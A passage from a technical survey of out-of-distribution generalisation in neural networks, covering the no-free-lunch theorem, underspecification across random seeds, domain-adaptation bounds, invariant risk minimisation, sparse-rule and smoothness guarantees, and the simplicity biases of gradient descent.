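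Aaronson and colleagues favour rules that depend on few features, and they prove a guarantee for such rules when the two distributions overlap in certain ways. They take a division of the world into features as given, so their theorem does not refute Goodman's argument either.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

The no-free-lunch theorem covers all possible rules, whereas Goodman's riddle involves only two. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues credit the best-known version of the theorem to Wolpert and Schaffer in the 1990s.

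A finite set of inputs $X$, each labelled 0 or 1, has $2^{|X|}$ possible labellings. A learner is given the labels of some inputs and predicts the rest. Averaged over all possible labellings with equal weight, every learner's predictions are exactly 50% accurate.

The proof counts the labellings that match the labels the learner has seen. Exactly half of them give any particular unseen input a 1, so whatever the learner predicts for that input is right in half the cases. With three yes-or-no features, for example, there are eight inputs. If the learner has seen five, the other three have eight possible labellings. Each of its predictions is correct in four of these and wrong in the other four, so a learner that always predicts the opposite does equally well on average.

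Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David gave a version of the no-free-lunch theorem in 2014 that doesn't average over problems. For every learner, there is some task on which it will probably do badly, even though another learner would do it perfectly.

These theorems do not imply that no general-purpose learner can work well. They give every labelling equal weight, which amounts to tossing a coin for each label, so a learner can infer nothing about the remaining labels from those it has seen. Zhang and colleagues created this situation when they trained networks on random labels. Natural data are very different because they can be compressed. At most one string of bits in about 500,000 can be shortened by 20 bits or more, yet Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of standard image datasets far below their original size. They could therefore reject, with extremely high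 confidence, the hypothesis that the labels were drawn uniformly at random.

They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, into images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks generalised although such tables have no spatial structure, and generalisation bounds accounted for most of their accuracy. One learner can therefore suit many real problems if those problems all tend to follow simple patterns.

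Assuming that the world is orderly eliminates nearly all of the $2^m$ labellings outside the support, which answers the no-free-lunch theorem. But more than one orderly labelling remains, so the assumption does not solve Goodman's problem. A world that followed the XOR rule would be almost as compressible as one that followed "cat or dog".

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

The rival rules matter because training does not always arrive at the same one, as D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out in-distribution data but may behave differently on other data.

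In an underspecified problem, a model that would work on other data performs just as well in-distribution as one that would not, and training may or may not find it. This differs from cases where a shortcut improves in-distribution performance. One network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The marks carried information missing from the rest of the image, so the best in-distribution model had to use them, and retraining would have produced the same fault.

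To test for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues repeated the same training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices in training such as the starting weights. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, all from the same pretrained weights. They tested the copies on artificially degraded ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in varied settings and positions.

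| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation across copies) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation across copies) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on degraded ones. On average, two copies gave different labels to 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs and 51% of ObjectNet photographs.

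The language experiment used BERT, a language model with 340 million weights. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times for each task, giving 100 models per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are, and the models' ratings had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.90 with people's. The stress test measured how strongly the models associated occupations with men or women, and compared this with the actual share of women in each occupation. Here the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. More accurate models were not much more likely to rely on gender, so doing well on the task did not require relying on it.

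A medical example used ten models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina and again differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Their performance varied more on images from a type of camera absent from training. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration (how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies) on the four familiar camera types, but clearly different calibration on the fifth. Only 287 images came from the new camera type, so this evidence is weaker than the ImageNet results.

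These experiments show that in-distribution accuracy does not determine some important behaviour. Pixelation lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 points on average, far more than the spread between copies, so most of the loss came from tendencies the copies shared rather than from the seed. D'Amour and colleagues argue that their method underestimates underspecification, because they mostly changed only the seed and kept many other arbitrary choices fixed, such as the size of each training step.

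### Newer results from language models

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale with small models. They pretrained 278 transformers on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never gave the models the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The OOD test mixed the two groups.

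The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, and the median accuracy on new in-distribution questions was 89%. Accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 62 of the 278 models clearly did better than chance. Choosing models by pretraining loss hardly helped. The 27 models with the lowest loss included two of the best 15, about as many as a random selection would.

The difference lay in the models' internal representations. When Yang and Park built the true coordinates into a similar model, its accuracy on mixed questions rose from 17% to 90%. When they added shuffled coordinates instead, accuracy stayed at 17%, although the model still learned the in-distribution task.

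Similar differences appear in models trained on ordinary text. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released 45 new training runs of the open Pythia language models in *PolyPythias*, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes. Yang and Park taught two of these sizes facts about invented people, cities and countries, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across ten seeds of the model with 160 million weights, and from 30% to 54% for the model with 410 million.

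Models trained with different random seeds sometimes split into two groups by performance instead of varying smoothly. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found such splits in tests of grammar, multiple-choice questions and inputs of unfamiliar length. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) describes models that had consistent training loss and in-distribution accuracy but differed in the grammatical rules they followed. Some used the structure of the sentence, some used the order of the words, and others kept oscillating between the two.

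Larger models may vary less between random seeds. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that more seeds succeed at a task as models grow. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found that the predictions of larger models with different seeds became more alike again late in training, while those of smaller models never did. But agreement about the next word does not guarantee agreement on an unfamiliar task. All the Pythia models in these experiments are also tiny by current standards, and hardly anyone can afford to pretrain a leading model ten times to check whether the findings hold at that scale.

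### When more data help

More training data can distinguish two rules only if the data include inputs on which the rules disagree. If the training distribution produces such an input with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent examples include none is $(1-p)^n$. For example, if the rules disagree only on photographs with a yellow pixel, and one photograph in 1,000 has one, about 3,000 photographs give a 95% chance of including at least one. If $p$ is zero, more examples from the same distribution cannot distinguish the rules.

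Even when $p$ is above zero, a few informative examples may not be enough in practice. In a set of 50,000 photographs, about 50 would have a yellow pixel, and a network could memorise those 50 and still apply the XOR rule to other images.

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the harder case with a standard epidemic model that has two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and only this combination can be estimated from early case counts. Both $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair of values, and less than 5% with the second. More precise counts from the early weeks would barely help distinguish the two. Later counts would, as would a separate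 study of how long patients stay infectious.

For a network, the equivalent is data from a different source, such as photographs with yellow pixels. Adding such data resolves the ambiguities that someone has thought of, but the enlarged dataset will have other features that never vary. BiT, for example, was pretrained on JFT-300M, a much larger image collection than ImageNet, and was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every stress test. Yet its copies still varied several times as much on most of these tests as on ordinary images, even though they all started from the same pretrained weights.

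The timing of the data can also matter. Yang and Park pretrained some models without any statement relating a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. They added those statements in a later round of training, before teaching the angle task. None of 25 runs rose above chance on mixed questions. The new data contained the necessary information, but the models' two separate maps did not merge.

Instead of adding data, one can restrict the model directly. D'Amour and colleagues studied models that predict kidney injury from hospital records, and found that the models relied to varying degrees on the time of day, which partly reflects hospital routine. A version trained without the timestamps was just as accurate in-distribution, so the in-distribution results gave no reason to prefer it. Choosing to remove the timestamps required knowing that hospital routines might change.

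## Guarantees for data of a different kind

Training data do not determine how a network behaves on other kinds of data, so any guarantee for a different test distribution $Q$ has to assume something about how $Q$ relates to the training distribution $P$. Theorists have proved many such guarantees, which differ mainly in their assumptions. For large networks, these assumptions are usually either false or impossible to check in advance.

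### Density ratios

One natural assumption is that training covered everything in the test distribution reasonably well. Suppose the right label for each input stays the same, and no input is more than $C$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $P$. Then

$$R_Q(f) \le C\,R_P(f),$$

because each mistake counts at most $C$ times as heavily as before. For example, suppose 5% of the training photographs and 20% of the test photographs show night scenes, and the mix is otherwise the same. Night scenes are four times as likely in the test distribution, so a network with an expected error of 1% has a test error of at most 4%. It reaches 4% if it makes all its mistakes at night.

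Aaronson and colleagues use a slightly looser version that ignores rare events. Let $\rho$ be the smallest ratio of training probability to test probability among all events with a test probability of at least $\epsilon$. A function with a test error of at least $\epsilon$ then has an error of at least $\rho\epsilon$ on the training distribution, so a large enough training set will almost certainly include an example it gets wrong. The number of examples needed grows roughly as $1/\rho$.

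Both versions fail when the test distribution includes inputs outside the support of the training distribution. In the cat-and-dog example, where a red pixel turns yellow in testing, $C$ is infinite and $\rho$ is zero. The ratio can also become very large inside the support, because small differences multiply. If an input has 100 independent features, each 1.1 times as likely in the test distribution as in training, the whole input is nearly 14,000 times as likely.

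### The HΔH divergence

A spam filter may work on a new user's emails even though it has processed almost none of them before. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) use this example in *A theory of learning from different domains* to motivate a coarser comparison of two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, which ignores differences that do not affect how the functions in the hypothesis class $H$ compare with each other.

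Take any two functions $h$ and $h'$ in $H$, and measure how often they disagree on training inputs and on test inputs. The HΔH divergence is twice the largest difference between these two rates:

$$d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q) = 2\sup_{h,h'\in H}\left|\Pr_{x\sim P}[h(x)\ne h'(x)] - \Pr_{x\sim Q}[h(x)\ne h'(x)]\right|.$$

It ranges from 0 to 2. The other quantity in the theorem is $\lambda$, the lowest combined error that a single function in $H$ can achieve on the two distributions, $\lambda = \min_{h\in H}[R_P(h)+R_Q(h)]$. Every $h$ in $H$ then satisfies

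$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q) + \lambda.$$

To prove this, let $h^*$ be the function that achieves $\lambda$. If $h$ is wrong on a test input, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. The test error of $h$ is therefore at most the test error of $h^*$ plus their rate of disagreement on test inputs. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on training inputs by at most half the divergence. On training inputs, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so the training disagreement rate is at most $R_P(h) + R_P(h^*)$. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

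Suppose a spam filter misjudges 3% of existing users' mail. The filter with the lowest combined error misjudges 1% of their mail and 2% of a new user's, so $\lambda$ is 3%. Suppose also that the pair of filters whose rate of disagreement changes most between the old mail and the new disagrees on 10% of the old and 18% of the new, so half the divergence is 8%. The first filter will misjudge at most 3% + 8% + 3% = 14% of the new user's mail.

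An engineer can estimate the divergence without labels. They can estimate a simpler version of it by training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs, since a small divergence means that no function in the class can do this well. Estimating $\lambda$, however, requires labels from the test distribution.

In the red-pixel case, $H$ contains both "cat or dog" and the XOR rule, which reverses the answer when the pixel is yellow. The two rules agree on every training photograph and disagree on every test photograph, so the divergence is 2, its maximum. The $\lambda$ term is zero because "cat or dog" is right on both distributions. The bound on test error is therefore $R_P(h) + 1$, which is vacuous because it is at least 100%.

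Aaronson and colleagues conclude that the condition is too strict because real cases almost never meet it. But no bound that covers every function in $H$ could do better here, because the XOR rule has a test error of 100%. A useful bound would have to treat the two rules differently.

Estimates from samples can also be too high. If a class of networks can fit random labels, as Zhang and colleagues found, one network in the class can output 1 on every sampled test input and 0 on every sampled training input. Comparing that network with one that always outputs 0 gives an estimated divergence of 2, even if both samples came from the same source.

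### What no learner can do without

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that a learner cannot, in general, avoid these terms in the bound by using unlabelled test inputs. The paper considered three assumptions: the labelling rule stays the same (covariate shift), the divergence is small, and $\lambda$ is small. Without labelled test examples, no algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift and only one of the other two assumptions.

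One of their examples has a small divergence but a large $\lambda$. Points lie at equal intervals along a line. The odd-numbered points form the training distribution and are all cats, and the even-numbered points form the test distribution and are all dogs. No point has two labels, so covariate shift holds. The hypothesis class consists of cut-offs, which label everything to the left of some position "dog" and everything else "cat". As the points move closer together, the divergence approaches zero, because every stretch of line contains nearly equal shares of the two distributions. Yet the cut-off with no training errors labels everything "cat" and is wrong on nearly every test point.

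The red-pixel case illustrates the opposite problem. Suppose a learner knows that one of two rules, "cat or dog" or the XOR rule, is right everywhere. Then $\lambda$ is zero and the labelling rule stays the same, but the learner can't tell from unlabelled photographs with yellow pixels which rule is right.

Covariate shift means that the inputs change but the rule for labelling them does not. This is a weak assumption for photographs, because two samples will hardly ever contain the same picture, so any labels are consistent with an unchanged rule. A common way to handle covariate shift is to give more weight to the training examples that resemble the test inputs. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe pairs of problems that look identical to the learner, but reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other.

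### A test on 12,000 networks

A loose bound could still be useful if it were lower for the networks that do better. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*, tested this on about 12,000 image classifiers with between 386,000 and 25 million weights. They used three collections of images, each divided into several environments, meaning separate data sources for the same task:

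- **RotatedMNIST** contains handwritten digits turned by different angles.
- **VLCS** combines photographs from four older datasets.
- **PACS** contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object.

They trained each network on some environments and tested it on another, with 100 random choices of training settings for each combination. They used the networks' internal representations of the images to calculate the divergence.

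The bounds were loose because the divergence was large, meaning that a classifier could easily tell training images from test images. But $\lambda$ was usually small, so the representations contained enough information to classify both sets. Vedantam and colleagues illustrate this with two clouds of points on a plane. The divergence is high because a straight line can separate the training cloud from the test cloud. But the boundary between the two classes runs straight through both clouds, so a classifier trained on one also works on the other.

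The bounds also ranked the networks poorly. With the HΔH divergence, the rank correlation between the bound and test error was about 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. That bound included $\lambda$, which requires test labels to compute. Without $\lambda$, the correlation fell to about 0.15. Error on new in-distribution images alone had a rank correlation of 0.71 with test error, so adding the divergence made the prediction much worse. Some quantities that are not based on a theorem did better, including one that needs only unlabelled test images.

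Engineers can also train a network to make its representations of training and test inputs indistinguishable, which lowers the divergence. But, as Vedantam and colleagues note, work from 2019 found that this can raise $\lambda$. For example, a network could represent cats in the test data the same way it represents dogs in the training data.

### Invariance across training environments

With data from several environments, a learner can check which patterns hold in all of them. Suppose the background of a picture matches its label (dogs on grass, cats on sofas) 90% of the time in one environment and 80% in another, while the animal's visible shape indicates the right label 75% of the time in both. A network trained in the ordinary way on the combined data will rely heavily on the background, which is right 85% of the time on average, and will usually be wrong in a third environment where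 most dogs are on sofas.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, looks for a representation on which the same final classifier is best in every training environment. The shape passes this test, but the background fails because the best classifier would treat it as 90% reliable in one environment and 80% in the other.

However, IRM can fail with so few environments. Suppose a second misleading feature, whether the animal wears a collar, matches the label 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second. Neither misleading feature passes the test alone. But if they are independent among animals of the same kind, the number of features that point to "dog" has the same distribution for dogs in both environments, and likewise for cats. This count would therefore pass the test, and IRM would use it over the shape because the two features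 are right 97% of the time when they agree. With a third environment, the count could fail the test, but then three misleading features might combine in a similar way.

IRM has also done poorly in practice. In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained more than 45,900 models for DomainBed, a benchmark of generalisation to new environments. When they chose among trained models in the usual ways, none of the specialised methods, including IRM, clearly beat ordinary training on the combined data.

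Later theory offers two explanations. *Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization* (2026) proves lower and upper bounds on OOD error. Under some conditions, minimising the average training error over all environments achieves the best possible error rate up to a logarithmic factor, without any estimate of how the test environment differs. A specialised method could then improve on it only slightly. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) derives a bound on error in other environments that depends on success in the training environments.

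Wang, Wu and Zhang instead attribute poor out-of-distribution generalisation to a shortage of training environments, and prove a lower bound on the number that any algorithm needs in the worst case. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds when the environments are drawn at random from a larger population. On this view, each environment is equivalent to a single example in classical theory, so a dataset with three training environments has a sample size of three, however many images it contains.

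The explanations are compatible, since ordinary training may be close to the best option and still do badly. *Rural Readiness* (2026) proves that if an adversary chooses the environments, learning can require many examples even when a classifier that is perfect on all the training environments would also be perfect on the test environment.

### Expansion functions

IRM assumes that patterns which hold across the training environments will also hold in new ones. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Theoretical Framework of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, turned this assumption into a precise condition. They call any number that a network computes from its input a feature, and define two properties:

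- **Variation** is how much a feature's distribution changes between environments, for inputs with the same label. It is the largest such change over all labels and all pairs of environments.
- **Informativeness** is how much a feature's distribution differs between labels. For each pair of labels, they take the environment where the difference is smallest, then average over the pairs.

An expansion function $s$ limits how much a feature's variation can grow beyond the training environments. If a sufficiently informative feature has variation $v$ across the training environments, its variation across all environments must be at most $s(v)$. The function must be increasing, satisfy $s(v) \ge v$, and approach zero as $v$ does. An informative feature that doesn't vary across the training environments therefore cannot vary anywhere.

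Ye and colleagues call a problem learnable if such a function exists. For a network with a linear final layer, they prove that the worst error over all environments exceeds the worst error over the training environments by at most a constant times $s(v)$. Here $v$ is the largest variation of any weighted combination of the features in the last hidden layer. They also construct problems where this gap is at least another constant times $s(v)$, so a much tighter bound would require further assumptions.

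The red-pixel problem is not learnable in this sense if the network can compute the XOR rule. The XOR feature is perfectly informative in training and its variation there is zero, but the feature reverses completely when the pixel turns yellow, which raises its variation to the maximum. No expansion function allows that increase.

To see whether expansion functions exist for real data, Ye and colleagues plotted about 2 million features from thousands of networks trained on Office-Home, a set of pictures of household and office objects in four styles. No expansion function covered every feature, because some uninformative features barely varied in training but varied a lot elsewhere. One existed for features with an informativeness above 0.15. But the plots required labelled data from the test environments, so an engineer could not have checked the condition beforehand.

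The theory did suggest choosing between trained models by their accuracy on held-out training data minus a penalty for variation. This raised average OOD accuracy from 84.9% to 86.6% on PACS, from 67.1% to 68.1% on Office-Home and from 75.7% to 76.3% on VLCS. These gains are small, and they do not show that the bound itself is informative.

### Sparse rules

The pixel's colour seems irrelevant because telling cats from dogs should not depend on it. Aaronson and colleagues base a guarantee on this intuition. Suppose each input has $n$ features and the true rule $f$ depends on at most $k$ of them. The learner considers only functions that also depend on at most $k$ features, and $d$ is the VC dimension of these functions once someone has fixed which $k$ features they may use. The theorem needs a number of training examples of order

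$$\frac{d + k\log n}{\epsilon},$$

ignoring further logarithmic factors. With high probability, every such function $h$ that fits all the training examples then has an error of at most $\epsilon$. This holds on the training distribution and on every test distribution that gives the same joint distribution to the features used by $f$ or $h$. All other features can change arbitrarily.

The proof is short. Whether $h$ and $f$ agree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features have the same joint distribution in training and testing, the error must also be the same, and a classical bound limits the error in training. The term $k\log n$ appears because the relevant features are unknown and there are at most $n^k$ ways to choose them. With $k = 10$, going from 12,288 features to a million raises this term only from about 94 to about 138.

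The theorem requires the distributions to match on the features that $h$ uses as well as those that the true rule uses. Otherwise $h$ could be the XOR rule, which also uses the pixel and fails even if only the pixel changes. If the learner may use only one feature, it cannot choose the XOR rule, and the guarantee covers yellow pixels. The theorem therefore gives a guarantee where the density-ratio and divergence bounds fail. It also allows an approximate match, using the ratio $\rho$ for the relevant features alone, but the learner then needs more training examples.

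A rule that depends on a few simple quantities may still involve every pixel, as the average brightness of a photograph is a single number but uses all 12,288 inputs. Aaronson and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which $f$ and $h$ each depend on at most $k$ weighted sums of the inputs, so each depends only on the input's projection onto a subspace of $k$ dimensions. The guarantee holds if the training and test distributions match after projection onto the subspace spanned by both sets of sums.

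This version requires many more examples. For a broad class of functions that includes networks built from the usual piecewise-linear units, the bound on the VC dimension contains a term $kn$, which is about 123,000 in the earlier example. Some growth in proportion to $n$ is unavoidable. The functions applied to the sums must also be fairly simple. A single fixed function of one weighted sum can give an infinite VC dimension if it oscillates forever, because different weights can then produce any pattern of labels.

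Trained networks rarely meet these conditions as stated. An ordinary image classifier has non-zero weights on every pixel, so $k$ equals $n$ and the theorem requires the whole test distribution to match. The first layer often has enough units to preserve every direction of the input, so the subspace version does not help either. A network might depend only very weakly on most features, but the theorems do not cover weak dependence. They also do not show how to find a sparse rule, or whether ordinary training tends to find one.

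Aaronson and colleagues did test the effect of sparsity on a much simpler model. They used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, training on 81,451 Californians and testing on 58,797 Texans. The model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. They varied the penalty and measured accuracy averaged over the two income groups:

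| Columns used, out of 711 | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The California results showed almost no sign of the decline in Texas. The number of columns cannot explain all of that decline, since accuracy in Texas fell by more than 5 points between 672 and 702 columns. Weakening the penalty also lets the weights grow, which may matter as much as sparsity. The experiment did not check the theorem's condition, because it compared the two states one column at a time and nobody knows which columns the true rule uses.

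### A bound based on smoothness

Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, avoid the need for overlap by comparing each test input with similar training inputs. They use optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another by moving probability from place to place. This pairs a cartoon cat, for example, with the photographs closest to it. Their bound is

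$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + L_h L'_\ell\, S_{\text{cov}} + L_\ell\, S_{\text{cpt}}.$$

$S_{\text{cov}}$ is essentially the average distance between paired inputs, and $S_{\text{cpt}}$ is the average difference between their labels. $L_h$ is the network's Lipschitz constant, the most that its output can change per unit of distance between inputs. $L'_\ell$ measures how fast the loss changes with the output, and $L_\ell$ measures how fast it changes with the label.

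This bound can be informative in the red-pixel case. If each colour value runs from 0 to 1, changing a red pixel to yellow moves the photograph by a distance of 1. Pairing each red-pixel photograph with its yellow-pixel copy makes $S_{\text{cpt}}$ zero. If the loss is the absolute difference between output and label, and the network's output changes by at most 0.05 per unit of distance, its expected loss rises by at most 0.05. A network that follows the XOR rule must change its output from 0 to 1 over the same distance, so its Lipschitz constant is at least 1 and the bound gives no useful guarantee for it.

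Chen and Xia tested the bound on the stability of mutated enzymes. They trained a three-layer network with 20 input features on one family of enzymes and tested it on 179 others. The actual errors were generally just below the bound. However, calculating $S_{\text{cpt}}$ requires labelled test examples, as does the bound for shifted data by Zhu and colleagues. The bound can still show how much of a failure comes from changed inputs and how much from changed labels.

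The bound is probably looser for large image classifiers. Tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can often alter such a classifier's answer, so its Lipschitz constant must be large.

### The assumptions compared

A guarantee is most useful if engineers can check its assumption before they have any labels from the test distribution, and none of these results fully allows that.

| Result | Main assumption | Can engineers check it without test labels? | Is it informative for large networks? |
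|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | No input is much likelier in testing, and the labelling rule stays the same | The ratio in principle, though not easily for images; the labelling rule no | No, since the ratio is often huge or infinite |
| Ben-David and colleagues, HΔH divergence | Functions in the class disagree about equally often on both distributions, and one of them works on both | The divergence yes, $\lambda$ no | No, since the divergence is usually large |
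| Invariant risk minimisation | Patterns that hold across the training environments hold in new ones | No | No, and it did not clearly beat ordinary training |
| Ye and colleagues, expansion functions | The variation of informative features grows by a limited amount | No | Slightly, as a guide to choosing models |
| *Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization* | Conditions under which ordinary training is nearly optimal | Not fully, since some link to the test environment is necessary | It helps explain why specialised methods gain little, but not how accurate a network will be |
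| Aaronson and colleagues, sparse rules | The true and learned rules use few features, and these overlap in training and testing | For the learned rule's features yes, for the true rule's no | No, since networks use nearly every input |
| Aaronson and colleagues, subspaces | The same, for a few weighted sums of the inputs | The same | Not shown |
| Chen and Xia, smoothness | The output changes slowly, and similar inputs have similar labels | The distance between inputs yes, the difference in labels no | Shown only for a small network |

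## Which solutions training prefers

Many rules fit the same training data, so a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends on its inductive bias. Gradient descent, which trains a network by making small weight changes that lower the loss, tends to produce smooth functions and functions with short descriptions. This preference often gives sensible answers beyond the training data, but it can also lead a network to learn a shortcut, because shortcuts are often simpler than the intended rule.

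### Smooth functions first

Almost any curve can be written as a sum of waves. Slow waves give its broad shape and fast waves add fine detail. Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network to fit a sum of ten waves, each with 5 to 50 cycles across the input range. The network used ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It learned the slow waves first, even when the fast ones were larger. This tendency is called spectral bias.

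Theorists can derive it for very wide networks, whose weights barely move during training. The error then splits into separate components, and after training time $t$ the share of component $k$ that remains is

$$e^{-r_k t}.$$

The rate $r_k$ depends on the architecture. For a two-layer ReLU network with inputs on a circle, it falls roughly as $1/k^2$, where $k$ is the number of cycles. By the time training has removed 99% of the error in the one-cycle wave, about 95% of the error in the ten-cycle wave remains.

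For inputs with two possible values, the counterpart of a slow wave is a function of low degree, meaning one that multiplies few features together. In the red-pixel example, let $a$ be $+1$ for a dog and $-1$ for a cat, and let $b$ be $+1$ for a red pixel and $-1$ for a yellow one. The intended rule is $a$, which has degree 1, and the XOR rule is $a \times b$, which has degree 2. The two are identical in training, where $b$ is always $+1$. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023), Abbe, Bengio and colleagues studied problems of this form, with part of the input space missing from training. Using proofs for simple models and experiments on small transformers, they found that training tends to produce the lowest-degree function that fits the training data. Some networks, such as those trained with larger steps, mixed in a little of the higher-degree alternatives.

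This bias is a reason to expect a network to learn the intended rule, but it doesn't answer Goodman's riddle, because recoding the inputs can give the XOR rule the lower degree. If the yellow pixel did reverse the correct label, a network with this bias would be wrong on every photograph that contained it.

### Short descriptions

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) looked for a more general preference. They used a small network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are $2^{128}$ (about $3 \times 10^{38}$) possible functions. They repeatedly set the weights at random, without any training, and recorded which function the network computed each time.

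A few simple functions came up again and again, whereas if every function were equally likely, the same one would practically never come up twice. Valle-Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 zeros and ones and measured how far a compression program could shorten it. Among functions with the same compressed length, the highest probability fell roughly exponentially as that length increased. Functions with short descriptions therefore occupy much more of the space of possible weights than others do.

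*Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) compared how often training reached each function with how often random weights that fit the training data would produce it. The two frequencies were strongly correlated. One interpretation is that training ends at a simple function mostly because random weights are more likely to produce simple functions.

The preference for simple functions also depends on the network's design and initial weights. Starting some networks with much larger weights weakens this preference, and they then generalise worse when the target is simple. *Neural Redshift* (2024) found that ReLU units and other common components create a bias towards simple functions, and that other choices can favour more complicated ones.

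### When the simplest fit is the right one

In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a guarantee for inputs outside the support of the training distribution. They began with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. Each image showed a circle, with three bits encoding the background (light or dark), colour (blue or red) and size (large or small). They trained the model on 50,000 images of each of four combinations, 000, 001, 010 and 100. When asked for the other four, which differ from 000 in two or three properties, the model drew them correctly.

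Many other behaviours would have fitted the training images equally well. To compare such alternatives in a simpler setting, Ge and colleagues trained a two-layer network to copy three numbers from input to output. They gave it 100 examples near each of four corners of a cube, and it also copied correctly at the other four. They then trained over 100 networks to copy at the first four corners but do something else at the rest, such as sending each corner to a random point or swapping zeros and ones. The sum of squared weights was consistently larger in these networks than in the one that copied everywhere.

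The theorem assumes what the experiment suggests. Let $\beta$ stand for a model's weights and $R(\beta)$ for a measure of complexity chosen in advance. Many settings of $\beta$ may achieve the lowest possible expected loss on the training distribution. The theorem assumes that the true model $\beta^*$, the one that works on both distributions, is the simplest of them. The learner picks the weights that minimise the training loss plus $\gamma R(\beta)$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Ge and colleagues consider two cases:

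- **Constant gap.** Every rival is more complex than $\beta^*$ by at least a fixed amount. The extra loss on the test distribution, compared with the true model's, then falls roughly as $1/n$ with $n$ training examples.
- **Vanishing gap.** Some rivals are almost as simple as $\beta^*$, but they must also have similar weights. If a rival's complexity exceeds that of $\beta^*$ by $g$, the distance between their weights is at most $g^\tau$. The extra loss then falls roughly as $1/n^{1-2/(3\tau)}$.

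The larger $\tau$ is, the closer together the weights of nearly equally simple solutions must be. The bound on the extra loss falls as $n^{-2/3}$ when $\tau = 2$, but only as $n^{-1/3}$ when $\tau = 1$, where reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as much data. At $\tau = 2/3$ the exponent reaches zero, and more data no longer improve the bound.

Unlike the density-ratio bound, the theorem allows the two distributions not to overlap. It relies instead on the assumption about $R$, which is just as hard to check, because an engineer would need to know the true model to confirm that it was the simplest. The theorem also requires the learner to minimise the penalised loss exactly and covers models with a modest number of weights, while large networks have many weights and are trained only approximately. Copying is also a particularly favourable task, because the right answer continues in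 a straight line beyond the training data.

### When the simplest fit is a shortcut

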